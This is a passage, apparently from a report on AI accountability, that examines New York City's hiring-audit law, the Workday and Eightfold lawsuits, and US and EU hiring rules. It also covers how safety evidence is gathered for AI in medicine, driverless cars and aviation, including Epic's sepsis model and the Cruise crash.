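Missing information about race and sex was a more common problem. It affected 83% of the audits, and in several of them the applicants with unknown details far outnumbered the rest. To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible selection rates for each group. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants have unknown details, then:

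s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

In the city's sample audit of a CV screener, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), a ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants were of unknown sex or race. If the white rate stays the same, the true ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants were Black and were rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they were all Black and were selected.

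In the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the applicants whose group is unknown probably don't all belong to the same one. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty, yet some vendors described the audits in sweeping terms. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases".

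The audits were also hard to compare over time. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### Why silence is uninformative

*Null Compliance* (2024) found no audit report or notice for most of the 391 employers it studied. The 155 students who searched spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices in total. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

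The study does not show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, or might use it but give another criterion equal weight. It might also have an audit that it has decided to hide. Outsiders cannot tell which is true. The paper calls this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

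Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers avoided the tools because of the law. Applicants to those employers may be better or worse off, depending on how fairly recruiters choose without the software.

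Employers' discretion also means that the published audits are probably more favourable than the unpublished ones, though nobody can say by how much. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 2024 study were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Lawyers may well advise employers not to publish, because a low ratio on a public website could help someone sue for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is small by comparison.

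### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

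Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that these involved the audits' quality, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers posted the results. Both work for DCI, a consulting firm that carries out such audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

All 32 companies had already published audits. The department worked from lists of them compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. It could therefore find faults in published audits but could not identify employers that had failed to publish a required one.

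The department relied on complaints to find such employers, but complaints rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls were misdirected. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, applicants who have received no notice have little reason to suspect they have anything to complain about.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, though its methods were unlikely to find any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer reviews of published audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. In 2026 the city also passed Local Law 25, which requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

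### Workday and its customers

A lawsuit can force companies to hand over evidence they would not publish. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known case about hiring software, the applicants have had trouble finding out which company has the evidence.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that Mobley says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform, often within minutes. Workday denies discriminating. It says its software evaluates only job qualifications and its customers make the hiring decisions.

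In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that they could use common evidence to show whether Workday's system disadvantages older people, regardless of how much weight each employer gives its recommendations. To show this, the applicants need to know who applied for each job, how old they were, how the software rated them and what happened to their applications.

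On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday, which built the software, produce the applicants' data. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that Workday's standard contract gives customers ownership of their content, including this data, so Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. But some employers had already told the applicants to get the data from Workday. The judge encouraged both sides to work out a solution.

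The applicants' lawyers also lost time. They received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025, but by mid-January, two days before a major deadline, they had not sent any of them a demand for evidence, according to an order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The order describes the case as potentially affecting hundreds of millions of people.

Beeler also ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday did not lose this protection by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet. A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias without showing a court what the tests found. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to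 put lawyers in charge of their testing. The protection may encourage companies to look for bias, since doing so doesn't create evidence against them, but it also keeps the results from applicants and outside auditors.

The protection has limits. PYMNTS, summarising an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday had to produce the historical data used in its bias audits. Beeler also ordered it to hand over reports on the make-up of its workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

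In June 2026 Judge Lin let several other claims proceed. One alleges that the software rejects people because of indirect signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. The logistics company's formula subtracts points for such gaps. An audit under New York's law would not test for this, because the law's audit requirement does not cover disability.

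Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked the court to reject the proposed class action and break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. Only records of which features were running for each job could settle that, and the applicants do not have them.

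The court is due to consider the class action in March 2027, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. If Workday succeeds in breaking up the age claim, the 15,000 people in it would have to sue individually. Few could afford to, since each would need much the same statistical evidence as the whole group.

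### Treating a score as a credit report

In their lawsuit against Eightfold AI, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik argue that the company's scores are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so their case does not depend on proving bias. Despite its name, the 1970 law also covers companies that collect or evaluate information about people and supply reports to employers, as background-check companies do.

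If the courts agree, an employer would need an applicant's written permission before obtaining a score. Before rejecting an applicant because of the score, the employer would have to give them a copy of the report and a summary of their rights. Eightfold would have to take reasonable steps to make its reports accurate, show people their files on request and investigate disputed facts, usually within 30 days.

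These duties would have helped the rejected logistics applicant more than a bias audit would have. With a copy of the report, the applicant could have seen that it listed a ten-month gap that did not exist and challenged the error before the company made a final decision.

Much depends on where Eightfold gets its information. The lawsuit alleges that it gathers data about applicants from outside sources. Eightfold says it uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided. If so, it can argue that it only processes the employer's own files and is not in the business of supplying reports. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that hiring scores could count as consumer reports, but it withdrew the guidance the next year, so the court will have to interpret the law without it.

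### The federal retreat and the states

New York's law was meant to work partly through federal enforcement, since an employer that published a low impact ratio risked an investigation by the EEOC, the federal agency for employment discrimination. That risk is now much smaller. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. The EEOC later told its staff to close most complaints based on disparate impact alone, and it plans to withdraw the four-fifths rule.

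The order binds federal agencies, not courts or private citizens. HRMorning's *AI Hiring Discrimination* points out that Congress wrote disparate impact into several laws and that people can still sue under them. Courts disagree about whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Judge Lin has ruled that they can, but two federal appeals courts have ruled that they cannot. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case is over.

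Without the EEOC, applicants have to find the evidence themselves, and the Workday case shows how hard that is. Some states have responded, including California, which since October 2025 has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. Its rules also make an employer's bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when someone sues. An employer that wanted to use its tests in its defense would probably have to disclose the results.

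Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned them from using it in ways that discriminate (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The law does not require an audit. Connecticut followed in October 2026 with a law that stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

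### The EU's rules and when they apply

The EU AI Act classifies software for recruiting, promoting, dismissing or monitoring workers as high-risk. In 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed the duties for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, though many guides still give the original date. Systems on the market by the new date will be exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

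From that date, vendors must design their systems to log events automatically, check their training data for bias and give employers usable instructions. Employers must keep the logs they control for at least six months and assign trained people with the authority to override the system. They must also tell workers and their representatives before introducing the system, and tell applicants when it helps make decisions about them. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

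Giving the score less weight does not exempt an employer from these duties, although it can in New York. Under the Act, a system's classification depends mainly on the purpose for which the vendor designed it, and a system that builds profiles of people is always high-risk. But the Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task, and its preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. A separately sold program that only extracts dates from CVs might qualify, so the misread date could go unchecked in the EU as well as in New York.

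The Act does not require an external audit of hiring software either. Vendors assess their own compliance, which is an organisational self-audit. Public authorities can demand the vendor's documents and training data, and sometimes its source code, but applicants and private auditors cannot. If logs are kept for only six months, they may be gone by the time an applicant complains.

In Europe, the GDPR gives applicants a right to correct their data and, when a decision is solely automated, a right to an explanation. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. The right to an explanation may therefore still apply when a recruiter approves the software's list, even if the employer argues that the recruiter made the final choice.

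### Whether recruiters correct the software

Laws and vendors rely on human reviewers. The EU requires them, New York exempts employers that give the software less weight, and Workday points to its customers' recruiters. Experiments suggest that reviewers often fail to correct biased recommendations.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations. The candidates' names and memberships suggested their race, and the researchers controlled the quality of the résumés. People chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the simulated AI favoured one race, people also favoured it in up to 90% of cases. Some did so even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

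The participants were not professional recruiters with a reputation to protect, so the effect might be smaller at work. But a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), had a similar result with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made simulated hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The fair AI led to less gender bias in their choices, so improving the software helped more than having a person supervise it.

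A more accurate hiring tool may also lead to worse decisions by making reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations on 44 résumés. Recruiters with the more accurate AI spent less time on the résumés and judged them less accurately than those with the weaker one.

Testing reviewers for unconscious associations may help. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people who took such a test first were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. Reviewers also need to see the candidates the software rejected. At the logistics company, the recruiter never opened the applicant's file, so he or she could not have noticed the misread date.

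An employer can measure whether its reviewers catch the software's errors. It could take 40 old applications that experienced recruiters have carefully assessed, attach wrong recommendations and mix them into an ordinary day's work. If the reviewers correct 30, the employer has some evidence that they are paying attention, but if they correct only four, it should not describe the process as human oversight. The overall rate at which reviewers overrule the software is much less informative, because they might be overruling it when it is right.

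### What each party needs

The table lists what each party would need to check a hiring decision, and how much of it current law provides.

| Party | What it needs | What current law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Notice that software will score the application | Illinois requires it. New York City requires it if the employer's tool is covered. The AI Act will from December 2027. |
| Applicant | The facts the software used, in time to correct errors | The GDPR gives access and correction, but often after the rejection. In the US, this depends on the Eightfold case. |
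| Applicant | The actual reason for the rejection | The GDPR covers solely automated decisions. The AI Act will cover more from December 2027. The US has no general duty. |
| Employer | The vendor's logs and bias-test results | In the US, this depends on the contract. The AI Act will require logging and instructions, but not full test results. |
| Employer | Evidence that its reviewers catch errors | No law in this section requires a test. The AI Act will require trained reviewers. |
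| Auditor | Results for each job at the real cut-off, by sex, race, age and disability | New York City requires figures for sex and race only, and allows pooled data and median scores. |
| Auditor | Access to the software, including the program that reads CVs | None for private auditors. |
| Regulator | A list of employers that use such software | New York City has none. A planned EU database will list systems, but not the private employers that use them. |
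| Regulator | Records that last long enough for a late complaint | California requires four years. The AI Act will require at least six months of logs. |
| Regulator | The power and staff to investigate without a complaint | EU authorities will have the power. The Comptroller found that New York City may do this but rarely does. |

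## Transparency in medicine, vehicles and aviation

When an AI system can injure people, explaining a decision to the person it affects matters less than it does in hiring. A patient who receives ten times the right dose needed someone to find the fault beforehand. If nobody did, investigators need to work out what happened before other patients are harmed in the same way. An auditor therefore has to estimate how often a system will fail when few or no failures have occurred, and be able to reconstruct events after an accident.

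### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails in a share p of trials, and one trial does not affect another. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials that a system with a failure rate of p would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

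The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If dangerous errors by a dosing program must affect fewer than one in 10,000 patients, the tester needs about 30,000 patients without such an error.

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. In 2013 US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 0.0000000109 per mile and 3/p is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

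This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the same confidence would take about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

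Driverless fleets have since driven far enough to test part of this. In 2025, researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving and reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. At the human rate, that distance would produce only about 0.6 deaths, so even zero deaths would show very little about the fatality rate.

The rule also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. A million miles driven in sunny Phoenix are weak evidence of safety in snow, and a major software update can make the earlier miles less relevant. In aviation, regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a large aircraft's system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, so a test would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

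### Safety cases

Testing alone cannot produce enough evidence, so engineers combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

Suppose the logistics company wants to run a driverless van in its depot yard, where people also walk. Part of its safety case might look like this:

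| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The van will not seriously injure anyone in the yard. |
| Argument | It detects people in time to stop. If it fails to, a separate device limits it to 5 miles per hour, and a pressure-sensitive bumper cuts the power on contact. |
| Evidence | The van stopped for a test dummy in 3,000 runs out of 3,000. The limiter and bumper passed their own tests. |
| Challenge | Every dummy was standing. Workers in the yard also kneel to check tyres. |

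By the 3/p rule, the 3,000 runs show that the van fails to stop for a standing dummy less than once in 1,000 encounters. If it meets people 200 times a day, that still allows a failure every five days. The claim therefore depends heavily on whether the limiter and the bumper would work when the detection software fails. A wheel might roll over a kneeling person's hand without the bumper touching the person. The company would have to test that case, redesign the van or keep people out of the yard.

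An auditor can attack a particular step in an argument like this, which is harder to do with a thousand pages of test results. But the person who writes a safety case usually wants it to succeed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and should instead try to show that it is unsafe.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case was recent, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards they identified "open". A safety case for an AI system could fail in the same way if the developer wrote both the claims and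 the challenges to them, so the challenges should come from someone who gains nothing from approval.

### Epic's sepsis model

In medicine, a system can fail often without anyone noticing, because the patients are already ill. Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, is hard to recognise early. The software company Epic Systems sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

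In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers got 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those it flagged had sepsis.

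Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news page from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. The researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

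Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Later outside validations of the model's first version at other sites scored from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). A hospital could not have used Epic's figure or Michigan's to predict how well the model would work on its own patients.

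In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site.

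The same study shows that a good average can hide differences between hospitals and a high rate of false alarms. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait for a score of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, and staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours.

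The accuracy figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour with no blood count available, because the new version's scores are unreliable in those cases. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The hospitals were already using the model when the study took place, so its alerts may have prompted the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not measure whether the model saved lives.

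In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used the second, better version of its sepsis model, while more than 100 still used the first. To test the model, outside researchers needed its scores, patient records and a clinical definition of sepsis, but not its code, so outcome analysis worked much as it did for hiring software.

### What the FDA requires

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical software as a device unless the law exempts it. Some software that advises clinicians is exempt. *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, from the law firm Haynes Boone, lists the conditions for exemption. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The evidence only partly supports giving explanations this legal role, since people who see explanations often still follow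 bad advice.

The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the changes were not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. The CITI Program, which trains researchers, notes that time-critical alarms, including sepsis alerts, still count as devices. A doctor with minutes to act has little chance to review the basis for an alert.

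In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA set out its approach to transparency for AI devices that need authorisation. It defines transparency as making important information accessible and "functionally comprehensible". Labels should disclose that the device uses AI and explain its inputs and outputs. They should also describe the data used to develop and test it, its known limitations, and its accuracy for groups such as women or older patients, with the uncertainty in each figure. A hospital could use these figures to see whether the test patients resembled its own. It might still miss a bias like those Wang and colleagues planted in medical models, which changed the treatment of particular groups without raising the overall error rate.

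The draft is not binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has made finishing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. The draft is also weaker on what happens after a device is released. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The draft encourages manufacturers to monitor performance, but the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device. Manufacturers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a missed case of sepsis may never be recognized as a malfunction.

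Models also change after approval. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can get approval for future changes in advance. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and what effect it could have. For example, a company might get permission to retrain a scan-reading model on images from a new type of scanner and release it without a new application, provided that the retrained model still finds at least 92% of tumours in a fixed set of test images.

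Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a change outside the plan can still require a new application. Changes made under these plans are easier for an auditor to predict than the silent updates researchers have detected in hosted language models. But approval of a plan is not approval of each result, so a hospital investigating an error still needs to know which version it was using.

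Generative AI, which writes text or produces images, does not fit these rules easily because testers cannot list all its possible outputs. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices and asked for comments. The paper sets no requirements for now. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it classifies risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this idea but wants refinements.

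### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

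Cruise had video and detailed logs, so within hours its engineers could reconstruct what the car had done. The next day, Cruise staff met officials from several agencies, including California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. The staff did not mention the dragging, and Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

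The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In its January 2024 report, the firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

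The regulators needed the complete video and logs, without depending on what Cruise's staff chose to mention. A better explanation method would not have helped them, because Cruise already knew what had happened. A rule could require companies to give regulators a copy of the raw data within a few days of a serious crash, along with a written account signed by a named manager.

### Crash reports and car recorders

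NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The June 2025 version of its order gives them five days to report the most serious crashes, such as fatal ones. Previously, they had to report these within one day and then file an update. The longer deadline gives companies time to establish the facts, but officials may not learn of a dangerous fault for several days.

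The reports cannot be used to compare companies' safety, because the order does not require companies to say how many miles they drove. A company with 40 crashes in 50 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with 10 crashes in 5 million. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their description of a crash confidential, which leaves the public with a count of crashes but little information about what went wrong.

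Most new cars have an event data recorder, which stores information such as speed and braking around a crash. US rules do not require one, but they set standards for those that manufacturers install. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that extends the pre-crash recording from 5 seconds to 20. The European Union requires recorders in all new cars. International rules for automated lane-keeping require a separate record of when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over.

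These recorders can show whether a person or the software was driving and what the car did before an impact, but they would not explain the Cruise collision. A conventional recorder covers only a fraction of a second after an impact, and the dragging began after the car had stopped. The recorder also does not store how the driving software classified the crash. That evidence was in Cruise's own logs.

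Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses some of these weaknesses. It allows the government to appoint inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent new ones rather than to assign blame, and it makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information or give false information. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will work.

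### Investigating air accidents

Aviation already has investigators of this kind. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, an international agreement, makes preventing accidents the only purpose of an investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not write the safety rules, so it can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does. Manufacturers and airlines help gather facts because they know the aircraft best, but the NTSB does its own analysis. Lawyers cannot use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so people have less reason to hide their mistakes from it.

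Large aircraft carry two crash-resistant recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound. After the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018, the data recorder showed that the two sensors measuring the angle of the nose to the airflow disagreed by about 20 degrees. The control software had relied on the faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Because the recorder held both readings and the software's commands, investigators could distinguish the false sensor reading from the software's response to it.

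In November 2018, investigators published the sensor readings from the first 737 MAX crash, but regulators let the aircraft keep flying until another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. Independent investigators who find a cause still depend on others to act on it. Before the crashes, the FAA had also delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees.

Recorders also fail if they do not keep data for long enough. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. The cockpit recorder kept only the most recent two hours and was left running after landing, so it recorded over the sounds of the accident. A US law passed that May extends the required recording to 25 hours.

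### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation engineers normally trace each part of a program to a written requirement and then test it. They cannot trace a neural network this way, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a runway in rain". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed a method called learning assurance, which applies similar discipline to the data and the training process.

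Suppose a company wants to use a camera system to find the runway during landing. It first defines the conditions in which the system will operate, such as daylight, visibility of at least 5 kilometres and runways without snow. It then shows that its training and test images cover those conditions, keeps the two sets separate, and estimates how well the model will handle new images. Finally, it checks that the model behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. If the company has few images of wet runways at sunset, it must collect more or exclude those landings.

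In its 2024 guidance, EASA also asks for a way to detect when the system is outside these conditions, and for recordings that let investigators explain the system's behaviour afterwards. The guidance covers models that assist pilots or work with them. It excludes models that keep learning in flight, so an investigator can rerun the same model that was on the aircraft.

In November 2025 EASA turned this work into its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, partly to align aviation with the EU AI Act. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy machine learning, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation. Learning assurance makes it easier to find gaps in the evidence, but the 3/p rule still applies. Nobody can collect billions of independent landing images, so designers still need a backup that does not depend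 on the model, such as a pilot who can see the runway or a separate navigation system.

### Which practices could transfer

Other users of AI could adopt several of these practices without waiting for an accident. An employer could define the CV formats its software can read and send CVs in any other format to a person. A vendor could file a change control plan with its customers before updating a model. Hiring software could keep a tamper-evident log, similar to a flight recorder. These measures cost money, but they can also be applied where the harm is not physical.

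Safety cases could transfer too, as long as someone settles what they should claim. Almost everyone agrees that the depot van should not injure people, but people disagree about whether hiring software is acceptable if it has equal selection rates, makes accurate predictions or meets some other standard. If the vendor chooses the claim, it could write a well-supported argument for whichever one is easiest to support.

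Accident investigation is harder to copy because it depends on accidents being rare and obvious. Everyone knows something went wrong when an airliner crashes, and crashes are rare enough for experts to spend a year on each. A hiring system might produce thousands of wrong rejections and thousands of correct ones, which look exactly alike. Airlines and manufacturers also share a strong interest in finding the cause, since a crash frightens passengers away from all of them. An employer loses little when its software rejects a good applicant, and may never find out.

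An AI system's errors can also go unnoticed when they cause physical harm. Each patient the sepsis model missed looked like someone whose illness had simply been hard to catch.

Where failures are hard to see, auditors can investigate a random sample of decisions as thoroughly as if each were an accident. If they found no faults in 300 of the logistics company's rejections, they could be 95% confident, by the 3/p rule, that fewer than 1 in 100 rejections were faulty. This would take a few weeks, whereas a carmaker would need years of driving to learn as much about deaths. But the figure would be only as reliable as the auditors' ability to recognise a faulty rejection, which requires an agreed standard for who should have passed.
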